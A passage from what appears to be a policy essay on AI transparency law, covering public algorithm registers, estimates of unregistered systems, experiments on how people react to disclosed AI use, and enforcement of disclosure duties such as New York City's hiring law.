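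The US inventory has the firmest legal basis, and some of its rules are worth copying. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), issued by the White House budget office (OMB), requires an agency that uses no AI to publish a statement saying so. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) lists 43 entries for The Hague and none for Maastricht, which has also joined the register. Without such a statement, a resident can't tell whether Maastricht has nothing to list or hasn't published its entries yet.

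The American questionnaire is weaker. It asks agencies to describe the system's outputs but not what employees do with them. It asks whether operators receive training and whether people can appeal, but only for high-impact systems already in full use. An agency could complete the form without disclosing whether an official ever reads a claimant's file.

Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish their own registers. Amsterdam's systems now appear in the national register too, where one entry gives "a general overview of the different types of shape recognition" that the city uses, including software that detects waste. Putting several systems in one entry saves work, but it tells residents little about each system and makes the register harder to check against other lists.

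### Missing systems

In March 2024, more than two years after the UK launched its standard, the register held seven records. Campaigners pointed out in Public Law Project's *ATRS joint letter* (2024) that the Home Office and the Department for Work and Pensions, which handle immigration and benefits, had never filed one. In the same month, the National Audit Office reported that only eight of 32 organisations surveyed were "always or usually compliant with the standard", according to Computer Weekly. A year later, a parliamentary committee complained that there were still only 33 records, according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*. Meanwhile, Public Law Project had compiled its own list of more than fifty automated public-sector tools, most of which researchers found through laborious work such as freedom-of-information requests.

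The UK government's *Working in the open* says that by the end of 2025 the government had published records for all the tools within the standard's scope that departments had identified by March 2025. This is progress, and the Department for Work and Pensions is now among the bodies with the most records. But the claim leaves out the many public bodies that work at arm's length from ministers, as well as any tools that were introduced after March 2025 or that departments failed to identify. Public Law Project wants a statutory duty to file records.

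The Netherlands has had a similar argument. The Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI and learned of 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the register (*AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, 2024). That figure understates the register's coverage, because the 433 included experiments and abandoned systems. Ministers have also said that bodies need not register experiments that don't affect citizens or companies, or systems whose effect is mainly indirect. But the tax authority fell short even by the government's own standard. It counted 84 algorithms with a significant impact and had published 35 entries, according to a 2025 letter in the papers of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

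In *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* (2025), the Dutch data-protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, called for government bodies to be required to register their algorithms. Two months later the Dutch Ministry of the Interior (2025) answered that a statutory duty was not yet appropriate. It preferred agreed standards and audits, and had asked the government's internal auditor to test the register's quality and completeness. The number of entries then rose by about 40%, from 1,034 in July 2025 to 1,450 in June 2026, so voluntary registration can work to some extent. But government bodies can delay promised registrations without breaking any law, and central government still has until the end of 2026 to register the algorithms it uses to select people for checks.

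In Canada's federal register, Das and colleagues found entries from only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies. They could not find Chinook, a well-known tool that immigration officials use when processing applications for visas, study permits and work permits. The immigration department may have left it out or listed it under another name, but either way, an applicant who searches for "Chinook" finds nothing. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the register as an early version that officials assembled from existing documents. They consulted the public in early 2026 and plan a second version by the end of the year.

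Even a statute doesn't guarantee a complete list. Congress's auditor, GAO, reviewed the inventories of 23 US agencies and recommended that 15 of them add required information and align their data with the guidance. NASA's inventory later grew from 18 entries to 425 in one year. The agency told FedScoop that its use of AI had not changed much and that it was now reporting research projects it had previously left out. A rising count may reflect better reporting rather than more automation. It may also include systems that nobody uses yet, since only 1,818 of the 3,611 American entries were in use or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

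### The criticism that registers list harmless systems

Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems in Canada's register are for government employees, and that many entries emphasise saving time. The Dutch auditor likewise concluded that about two-thirds of the systems it counted mainly improve internal work and don't directly affect the public. Anyone who wants to know how the state makes decisions about people has to find the relevant systems among transcription tools and office chatbots.

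A system used by employees can still cause harm. Fuzzy Search, for example, helps border officers choose which travellers to examine. A register should sort entries by whom the decision affects, because sorting them by who operates the software would put Fuzzy Search in the same category as a meeting scheduler.

The larger problem is that deployers rate their own systems. The Dutch auditor warned that organisations have an incentive to call a system minimal-risk to avoid stricter requirements. American agencies can avoid them in a similar way, because a system counts as high-impact only if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision. In the 2025 inventory, agencies listed 110 uses that would ordinarily be presumed high-impact but that they had decided were not. The analyst Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop that many justified this by saying AI was not the principal basis. Sorelle Friedler,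 a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the system is part of the decision-making process at all. That is the better test for a register, as it is for individual notices.

Some exemptions also cover systems that only look harmless. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses together, without details. Most are trivial, like booking travel, but they include summarising long reports and writing first drafts of documents, both of which can shape a decision about a person. Agencies must still report high-impact uses separately, but an agency could argue that a summary doesn't qualify because it is never the principal basis for a decision.

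Supporters of a broad register usually reply to critics that unimportant entries do little harm and that the list has other uses. Canada's government, for example, wants its register to help departments avoid building the same tool twice. This argument is reasonable if readers can filter the list. A drafter can require each entry to state whether the system is used in decisions about people or organisations, and require a full description only if it is.

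Another objection is that ordinary people don't read registers. Gavin Freeguard of Connected by Data, a British campaign group, answers in the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* that civil-society organisations can read the records and tell the public what they find. That may be enough for public oversight.

Governments also deliberately leave some systems or details off their registers. The UK allows exemptions where publication could harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a process. The Dutch government lets bodies omit selection criteria that fraudsters could exploit, if they can justify doing so. The US rule, set by OMB, is the best model because it requires agencies to remove only the details they can't release and publish the rest. They may not withhold an entry to hide an error or "prevent embarrassment to an organization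 or agency". However, the rule exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies entirely.

### Estimating how much is missing

Someone who compares a register with a second list, compiled separately, can estimate how many systems are on neither. Suppose a government's register names 60 systems, a search of its contracts finds 80, and 24 are on both lists. The register then holds 24 of the 80 systems in the contracts, or 30%. If it holds the same share of all the systems in use, its 60 entries are 30% of the total, and the total is 200. The standard formula gives the same answer:

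60 × 80 / 24 = 200

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Here the two lists together name 116 different systems (60 + 80 − 24), which leaves an estimated 84 that are on neither list.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a system on the register is no more or less likely than any other to turn up in the contract search. This is rarely true. A large, expensive system will probably be on both lists, while a spreadsheet formula that one office uses to rank applicants may be on neither. This makes the overlap larger than it would be if the lists were independent, so the estimated total is too low and the register looks more complete than it is. The table shows how large the error can be, using the same invented lists but separating large systems from small ones.

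| | Large systems | Small systems | All systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the register | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Found in contracts | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| On both lists | 21 | 3 | 24 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Share on the register | 60% | 7% | 12% |

Estimating each group separately gives a total of 500 systems instead of 200, so the register holds 12% of them rather than 30%. But the estimate for small systems rests on only three matches. With five, it would fall from 450 to 270. An auditor should publish the range of plausible totals alongside the estimate.

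Shared sources cause the same error. Canadian officials built their register partly from impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests. A researcher who compiled a second list from those documents would find many of the same systems, and the overlap would prove very little.

The estimated total can also be too high. Campaigners who look for hidden systems may ignore those the government has already published, so their list overlaps too little with the register. Similarly, if a contract search finds Chinook and the register lists it under another name, the comparison counts one system as two. A contract search will also miss most software that a government wrote itself, and Canadian departments developed about 43% of the registered systems in-house. The contracts should therefore be compared only with the bought systems on the register.

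An auditor with the power to enter offices can avoid most of these problems by choosing offices at random and listing every system that staff there use in decisions. The share of those systems that appears in the register is a direct estimate of the register's completeness, even if large systems are easier to find in contracts. The auditor should start from the decisions and ask how staff make each one, because an official who has used the same scoring spreadsheet for ten years may not think of it as a system.

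### Registers for businesses

All the registers described so far cover public bodies. The nearest equivalent for businesses is the EU database that the AI Act creates. Under Article 49 of the act as adopted in 2024, developers must enter most high-risk systems in the database before putting them on the market, and public authorities must register their use of such systems. Entries about policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see. The public is unlikely to learn much from the database before the postponed high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

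The main gap is that private deployers don't have to register. The invented employer bought a model that scores job applications, so the public could look up the product, its purpose and its developer. The database would not show that this employer uses the model, that it set a cutoff score, or that the cutoff eliminated 5,000 applications. The developer couldn't supply those facts even if the law required them, because they depend on how each customer uses the product.

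The Dutch data-protection authority has encouraged other sectors to build registers, but a company has little reason to volunteer if its competitors stay silent. A legal duty would remove that disadvantage. The employer's annual entry could be as short as this:

> We received 10,000 applications for one job. Software rejected 2,000 because it found no valid licence and 5,000 because they scored below a cutoff set by the head of recruitment. No person read those 7,000 applications. Recruiters received the other 3,000 in order of score, rejected 2,400 and invited 600 applicants to interview.

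Businesses would object to the cost and to helping their rivals. The cost should be modest for an employer that already sends statements of roles, because it can count the decisions in the log that produces those letters. A rival could learn little more from the register entry than from the letters. A lender that handles only a few unusual loans has a better objection, since totals could identify a borrower. The law could let it combine small categories or report totals that cover several years.

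Exempting small organisations from the register makes more sense than exempting them from individual notices, because nobody loses the chance to contest a decision when a small landlord is left off the register. The exemption should depend on the number of decisions, not revenue. If 500 small landlords use the same screening software, the law could require its developer to report how many customers it has and how many tenants the software assessed. The public could then see how widely landlords use the software without each landlord filing an entry.

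Where businesses publish their entries also matters. Australian government agencies must post statements about their use of AI, but many are hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). US agencies post their inventories on their own websites in a standard machine-readable format, and OMB combines them into one file. A consumer or employment regulator could do the same for companies. Borrowers who want a human underwriter could then compare lenders, and the regulator could check whether the number of refusals in each lender's entry matches the number of letters it sent.

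## Testing how people respond to being told

Even an accurate letter may not have the effect a drafter wants, because that depends on how people react. An applicant who learns that software rejected her may trust the employer less, think the decision unfair, or act, for instance by asking for a review or applying elsewhere. These three reactions are easy to confuse, but one doesn't necessarily lead to another. She might distrust the employer and still accept that she lacks the licence, or think the decision fair and ask for a review because it is free.

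### Trust in people who admit using AI

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people trust someone less after that person admits to using AI. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust fell even when they reworded the admission or made it compulsory, which suggests that companies could lose trust by disclosing their use of AI even if the law requires them to.

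In a follow-up reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann asked 130 people to imagine that an acquaintance in human resources had told them she now used ChatGPT to screen applicants. Seventy-six participants (58%) had concerns about whether this was appropriate, and one accused her of "taking the easy route". In a second experiment, also with an imaginary case, disclosing AI use made a person's work seem less typical, and therefore less committed and less authentic, which lowered trust.

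These experiments compare admitting AI use with saying nothing. People who hear nothing may assume that a person did all the work, so some of the trust they lose on learning the truth was based on a mistake. The experiments also concern people who are expected to do their own work. An applicant who spent an evening on her covering letter may well expect a recruiter to put in similar effort, but few bank customers imagine that a person works out their credit limit.

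### The same advice under different labels

Other researchers keep the advice the same and change only who supposedly gave it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed 138 radiologists and 127 other doctors eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, two of which were wrong, but the experiment attributed them to an AI in one condition and to an experienced radiologist in the other. Radiologists rated the supposed AI's advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, while the other doctors showed no clear difference. The label did not significantly affect how often either group reached the right diagnosis, and wrong advice misled both groups under either label.

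The gap in ratings disappeared in a second experiment. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave 222 doctors only correct advice, and neither group rated it significantly differently under the two labels. Radiologists were slightly more confident in their diagnosis when they thought the advice came from an AI. The use of only correct advice may not explain the change, because the gap in the first experiment was about the same for right and wrong advice. Doctors' attitudes may have changed, but two experiments can't establish a trend.

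Adding a person to an AI label doesn't always make people trust the advice more. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* tested this with 1,050 people, who read medical advice labeled as coming from a human, an AI or both. They rated advice labeled as human more reliable than advice labeled as AI by 0.28 standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary between people. They rated advice labeled as coming from both no higher than advice labeled as coming from an AI alone.

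Job seekers responded very differently. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, 1,919 Americans each made eight choices between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. They were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a human decided after AI suggestions than if AI decided alone. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants had almost the same effect, 28.5 points. The two groups may have differed because the patients were judging advice they could ignore, while the job seekers were choosing who would have power over them.

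People's responses also depend on the kind of decision. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment in which people found algorithms about as fair as humans at scheduling and assigning work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating employees. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*, in which Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues reviewed 53 studies, also links algorithmic decisions to lower trust and perceived fairness. But in an experiment with 929 people, Pfeuffer found that the best single predictor of how fair an AI's decision seemed was whether the outcome was favourable. Notices of adverse decisions go only to people with unfavourable outcomes, so a drafter has reason to be wary of results from participants who imagined a favourable one.

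### Whether algorithm aversion has faded

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to rely on algorithms, even good ones. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. If one random person rated an AI and another rated a human, the AI would get the lower rating about 56% of the time.

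*Descriptive Statistics* reports that average aversion to AI fell from 0.42 standard deviations in 2015–2019 to 0.12 from 2020 on. At those averages, the AI would have got the lower rating 62% of the time in the earlier period and 53% in the later one. In the later period, people no longer thought AI less competent than humans, but they still liked it less and were less willing to use it. The newest studies in the analysis date from 2023, so it can't show how people respond to current models.

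Across all years, aversion was still 0.45 in law and public safety and 0.40 in social welfare, where decisions can take away people's freedom or income. It was 0.28 when the AI acted largely on its own, but there was no clear aversion when its autonomy was limited. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) summarises a separate analysis of 163 studies, which found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. Better software can satisfy the first condition, but a claimant who wants a person to consider her circumstances may still object.

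Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that aversion shrinks as experiments become more realistic. This is doubtful for real-world settings, because only 21 of the 440 results came from the field, and those showed an average aversion of 0.25, slightly more than the rest.

### What people do in real cases

*Machines versus Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a well-known field experiment on sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. When customers weren't told they were talking to a chatbot, chatbots sold as much as proficient employees. Telling customers before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%, according to the abstract of the journal version, *Machines vs. Humans*.

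A later experiment, reported in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, found a much smaller effect. A truck-sharing platform's voice chatbot called 11,000 drivers, who were about 11% less likely to respond if it identified itself as a chatbot at the start. A driver looking for work has more reason to stay on the line than someone receiving a sales call, so the smaller effect may not mean that people have got used to chatbots.

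Job applicants seem fairly tolerant of an AI interviewer. In *Voice AI in Firms*, a study of 70,884 applications, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them. The AI identified itself at the start, and applicants knew that a human recruiter would make the hiring decision. About 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. Applicants assigned to the AI and those assigned to a human were about equally likely to accept a job offer and to recommend the firm, and 78% of those with a choice picked the AI. Because the AI always identified itself, the experiment can't separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of talking to a machine.

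Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to an advance notice of a decision, reported in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. They invited 2,535 real applicants for US technology jobs to record an interview, and told about half that AI would assess it and the others that the hiring team would. Applicants who expected AI were 3 percentage points less likely to complete the interview, a difference that chance could explain. Asking for video instead of audio reduced completion by 6 points, and asking for a recorded interview instead of a simple confirmation of interest reduced it by 45. Applicants evidently cared much more about what they had to do than about who would judge it. Still, the results are compatible with AI assessment having any effect from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 1.

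The table shows where researchers measured each reaction.

| Reaction | Imaginary or simulated cases | Real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Schilke and Reimann; Gaube and colleagues | Jabarian and Henkel, in a survey of applicants |
| Acceptance of the decision | Pfeuffer | Not measured after a refusal |
| Leaving or going elsewhere | *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, as a stated choice | Luo and colleagues; Jabarian and Henkel; Avery and colleagues |
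| Asking for a review | Not measured | Not measured |

The last row shows the most serious gap, because helping people contest errors is the strongest reason for the right. None of these experiments followed people who had lost a real job, loan or benefit to see whether a clearer notice led them to challenge the decision.

### Whether a bad reaction counts against the right

Lobel worries that disclosure makes people distrust good systems, and she cites the radiologists' lower ratings as evidence. Her essay leaves out that the AI label did not make their diagnoses worse. The experiment supports her claim that labels change opinions, but it does not show that people then make worse decisions.

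The interviews in the Philippines fit her argument better. Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% got job offers, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human. The 5% who ended the interview may have given up a better chance of an offer, although nobody knows how they would have done if they had stayed.

Her objection applies mainly to notices given before a decision, when a patient can still refuse a good treatment or an applicant can withdraw. Once software has rejected someone, that person can only ask for a review.

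Supporters of disclosure reply that people are entitled to the truth whatever they do with it. YouGov summarises one article that cites an 80% fall in chatbot sales but still argues that consumers should have a right to know.

The job seekers' choices give this reply some support. The value they placed on an appeal changed by less than 3 percentage points as wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%. If they had wanted an appeal only to correct errors, they should have valued it more when the system made more of them. The researchers infer that applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake. But participants did not learn how well the appeal worked, so some may have doubted it would fix anything. They were also judging a right to appeal, which most people value more than a right to know.

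How much people's reactions should matter depends on the purpose of the right. If the right exists to protect dignity, a loss of trust is a reason to improve the wording of the notice, not to withhold it. If the purpose is to correct errors, a notice that leads to no corrections has failed, even if people like receiving it.

### How deployers may respond

A business might hide its software because, in the sales experiment, only about 20 customers would buy after disclosure for every 100 who would buy from an undisclosed chatbot. Schilke and Reimann warn that the loss of trust can encourage concealment and leave those who comply worse off. They also found that being exposed later reduces trust more than disclosing does, according to a summary from the University of Arizona. Suppose a company loses 10 points of trust if it discloses and 25 if it is exposed. Hiding the software then loses less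 trust on average if the chance of exposure is below 40%, so the effect of a disclosure duty depends heavily on whether anyone can detect a breach.

A company can also comply in a way that weakens the effect of disclosure. Luo and colleagues found that disclosing the chatbot later in the call hurt sales less, and the truck platform got more responses by adding filler words that made its chatbot sound human. Under a duty to disclose "at some point", companies would therefore have reason to wait until the customer is nearly committed, so the statute should specify when they must disclose.

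Employers also have an incentive to add a token reviewer. Job seekers liked a system in which AI screens applicants and a human decides among those who pass almost as much as one in which a human decides after AI suggestions, with a difference of only 3 percentage points. The invented employer uses the first system, and its software rejects 7,000 people before a recruiter sees anything. It could still advertise that "a human makes the final decision" and gain most of the goodwill. The reviewer's credentials may help too. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found that the profile of the person who intervenes affected how able and honest people thought that person was. An employer could therefore give the reviewer a senior job title, which is cheaper than paying for an hour of a senior person's time.

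Some deployers might drop useful tools instead. The recruiters in the Philippines expected the AI interviewer to do worse than human interviewers, but it raised the number of applicants who started work by 18% and the number still employed after a month by 17%. The updated *Voice AI in Firms* (2026) adds that the people hired were no less productive. A firm that dropped the tool for fear of applicants' reactions would have lost these gains to avoid a fairly small number of walkouts. Dropping a tool is a better outcome if the deployer can't explain what it does.

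When people can choose between a human and a machine, the employer may also draw conclusions from their choice. In an experiment in the Philippines, applicants who chose the AI had lower test scores on average. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model based on this experiment. In the model, employers who use the choice as a signal hire more accurately but leave weaker applicants worse off. A law that offers an opt-out should forbid employers from considering who used it.

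### A pilot test before fixing the wording

A drafter could run two experiments with an employer that hires often, one on the notice given before the decision and one on the refusal letter.

For the first, the employer would randomly show applicants either a vague notice or one that explains which applications nobody will read, then count how many people finish applying. It could also test a more detailed notice. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), which is about AI disclosures to news readers, points out how little researchers know about the effect of detail in such disclosures.

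A notice may still do harm even if chance could explain the test result. The drafter should decide beforehand how large a fall in the completion rate would matter, then test whether the real fall is smaller. If about 40% of people finish, as in the study by Avery and colleagues, ruling out a change of 5 percentage points takes roughly 1,650 people per version, and ruling out 3 points takes about 4,600. These figures assume that the notice has no real effect and give the test an 80% chance of ruling out a change of that size.

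The second experiment should use real refusals. Every letter has to be true, so the employer can't tell some people that a machine rejected them and others that a recruiter did. It can vary how much it tells them:

- **Letter A** states only that the employer uses automated tools, plus anything the law already requires.
- **Letter B** adds a statement of roles.
- **Letter C** also adds the main facts behind the refusal, such as a licence that the software couldn't find.

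All three letters should offer the same review with the same deadline, or the test would measure the offer as well as the wording. The employer should assign letters at random within each step, so that people who failed the licence check are compared only with each other. A short survey can ask about trust and fairness, while the employer's records show who asked for a review, corrected their data or applied again.

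The number of review requests is a poor measure of success. In this invented example, each letter goes to 1,000 rejected applicants, 50 of whom the employer rejected wrongly, and every review reaches the right result.

| | Letter A | Letter B | Letter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected people who ask for a review | 5 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Rightly rejected people who ask for a review | 95 of 950 | 380 of 950 | 90 of 950 |
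| Total requests | 100 | 400 | 120 |
| Errors corrected | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Requests per corrected error | 20 | 20 | 4 |

Letter B corrects four times as many errors as Letter A but costs four times as much. Letter C does better because people can tell whether the fact behind their refusal is wrong. To find out how many wrongly rejected people never asked, an independent recruiter would have to reread a random sample of the other applications without knowing which letter each person received.

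The drafter should also write down in advance which results would change the wording. A fall in trust alone should not change it, since an employer that wrongly rejects one applicant in twenty deserves to lose some trust. A much better reason to rewrite a letter would be that wrongly rejected people who received it were no more likely to ask for a review than those who received the vague letter.

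Nobody should lose a job because of the test. The employer could run it on a pool it keeps hiring from. At the end, it could send everyone the fullest letter and give those who had received a shorter one a new deadline while places remain.

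## Enforcing the right and finding undisclosed use

A pilot can improve only the letters that an employer sends. If an employer tells nobody about its software, the people it rejects have no reason to complain, because their refusals look like those from an employer that uses none. A partial breach is easier to catch, because an applicant may spot that the link in her notice doesn't work or that a friend got a fuller letter. A regulator that waits for complaints will therefore tend to catch careless deployers and miss those that hide everything.

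### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is the best-documented test of this problem. Mayuga (2025), then the city's commissioner for consumer and worker protection, told the city council that employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they will use the tool and what it assesses, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion based on other factors. Two employers can therefore use the same tool but have different duties to candidates, depending on how much weight each gives its output.

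For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for these audits and notices in autumn 2023 as a determined job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer's website and job pages. They found 18 audits and 13 notices among 391 employers, including 14 audits and 12 notices among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of warehouse or shop staff. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

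The missing notices did not prove that anyone had broken the law. An employer may have used no such tool, decided that its tool fell outside the law, or sent its notices by email, all of which can be lawful. It may also have been unaware of the law, not yet found an auditor, withheld a finished audit, or posted the documents where hardly anyone would find them. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but not those that break the law. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 answered and 23 said the law did not apply to them, which may have been true in every case but which job seekers had no way to check.

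Employers may also have published mostly favorable audits. Of the 386 ratios in the published audits comparing how different groups fared, only nine were below 0.8, the level at which US regulators begin to suspect discrimination. In a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have less reason to hide a statement of roles, because it contains no statistics on race or sex that a plaintiff could use.

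New York City's own checks found very little. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144 in the law's first two years. The auditors phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that hotline staff told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department received two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

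The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. But researchers or campaigners had listed all 32 because the companies had published audits, so an employer that disclosed nothing would not have been on the list.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. This reasoning is circular, because a department that waits for complaints will see little evidence of breaches that nobody knows about. The department accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complained, or to set up a process for finding unreported breaches.

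Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. More staff can find employers that ignore the law, but an employer can still avoid the law by giving the software's score slightly less weight than another factor.

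### Asking the company directly

People who received no notice can still use an access request to ask a company whether software made decisions about them. Wulf and Seizov (2022), in *Please understand we cannot provide further information*, used the GDPR to ask 100 companies and public bodies operating in Germany about AI, algorithms and automated decisions. They or their colleagues already had accounts or other dealings with these organisations. By their assessment, 18 organisations explained their use fully, 45 explained it partly, six gave unclear answers and 31 reported none. Replies took 23 days on average and 112 at most, and 15 organisations needed at least four messages.

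Companies in the same business gave very different answers. British Airways and Delta reported no automated processing, Ryanair described software that assigns seats to keep the aircraft balanced, and Lufthansa mentioned automated checks on payments. Two car-sharing companies, DriveNow and WeShare, said they used no algorithms, which is hard to believe because they track cars across a city.

Wulf and Seizov conclude that companies under-reported their use, probably because they lacked a clear standard rather than because they meant to deceive. The researchers inferred this from what is normal in each industry, since they could not inspect the companies' systems. They could check only for cookies, which all the companies' websites used but only about a third of the sample mentioned. Cookies are seldom used to make important decisions about people, so this omission mostly shows that companies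 understood the question differently. Some of the 31 may also have been right to report none, since the GDPR's duty is limited to solely automated decisions.

Few people make requests in any case. Wulf and Seizov also surveyed 835 people in Britain, and about 90% had never made a request about how an organisation processed their data. More than half didn't know whether an algorithm had ever made a decision about them. A law that relies on requests should at least require a precise denial, such as "no software rejected, scored, ranked or summarised your application", which an inspector can check. "We do not use automated decision-making" lets the company choose what counts as automated decision-making.

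### Fines

New York City can fine an employer $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Violations accumulate daily, but *Null Compliance* found the law unclear on whether to count them by system, applicant or job posting. The answer matters a great deal to an employer deciding whether to hide its software.

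An employer that cares only about money will weigh the cost of complying against the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. In the table, complying costs $20,000 a year (an invented figure), the chance of a fine is 1%, and any fine the city imposes is the maximum.

| How the city counts violations | Maximum fine | Expected fine at a 1% chance | Chance above which complying is cheaper |
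|---|---|---|---|
| By day, for a tool used for 30 days | $44,000 | $440 | 45% |
| By day, for a tool used all year | $546,500 | $5,465 | 3.7% |
| By applicant, for 10,000 applicants | $14,999,000 | $149,990 | 0.13% |

If the city counts violations by day, hiding the tool is much cheaper than complying. Suppose 10,000 employers use such tools. Giving each of them a 3.7% chance of a fine through random inspections would take about 370 inspections a year. At 40 hours each, those would occupy about eight full-time inspectors, even if they never missed a hidden tool. Counting each missing notice as a separate violation has a much larger effect and costs the city nothing, though the law should cap the total so that one faulty template doesn't bankrupt a small firm.

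The cost of complying can also be much higher than the price of an audit. If an employer fears that publishing its results would add $100,000 in legal risk, complying would be cheaper only if the chance of being fined for a year of hidden use exceeded 22%. A drafter who combines a duty to tell people with a duty to publish evidence of bias may therefore get less compliance with both. Fines also don't compensate the rejected applicant, because the money goes to the government.

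### Making the decision void

French law gives the affected person a more direct remedy. If a public body makes a fully automated decision and leaves out the required mention of the algorithm, the decision is void. This suits decisions that take something away. Under this rule, someone whose Robodebt letter didn't mention the software would have owed nothing until the government issued a proper decision. Ethel Jacobs in Arkansas could have kept her 46 hours of home care a week in the meantime.

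Voiding a decision because it lacked the required disclosure helps much less when the decision was a refusal. An employer whose refusal is void still has no duty to hire the applicant, and may have already filled the job. A public body can reissue the same decision with the disclosure added. Only the recipient should be able to invoke the rule, since otherwise an agency could use its omission to take back a benefit it had granted.

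The French rule also has a gap. Agencies must mention the algorithm even in partly automated decisions, but leaving out the mention voids only fully automated ones. An agency that leaves it out therefore has a good reason to claim that an official was involved, and a court would have to test whether the official played a real part. The recipient must also find out about the software before the deadline for an appeal.

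### Private lawsuits

A lawsuit can compensate the people affected, and their lawyers can obtain company records that no applicant would get by asking. Suppose a law awarded $100 for each missing notice. Hardly anyone would sue for $100, but the invented employer's 9,400 rejected applicants could together claim $940,000. The employer would then risk lawsuits from applicants as well as action by a busy regulator.

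Job applicants in the United States are already using the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 to challenge undisclosed scoring. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* tests whether a company that scores applicants without telling them has the duties of a credit-reporting agency. Eightfold supplies the software, so a win for the applicants could affect many employers at once.

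Lawyers may sue over trivial faults, and companies may respond with blanket warnings like those that California's chemical law produced. A statute can reduce this risk by allowing lawsuits over a missing or false notice but not over a wrong version number that the deployer promptly corrects. People can sue only if somebody discovers the software, so lawsuits work best alongside ways of finding it.

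### One enforcer and a chance to cure

Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new law. If a breach can be cured, the attorney general first sends the deployer a notice and gives it sixty days to fix the breach. The attorney general can skip this step if the deployer broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, and the whole provision expires in 2030.

This is a reasonable way to treat a landlord who misread a new law. But a deployer that can plausibly plead ignorance can also expect no fine for a first breach, even if it is caught. It can wait until the attorney general writes before it sends any notices. An employer that does this has complied on paper, but by then the vacancy has probably gone and the applicant still has no job. The law lets the attorney general decide whether a breach can be cured, so the attorney general could announce that a missing notice can't be cured once the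 vacancy has gone.

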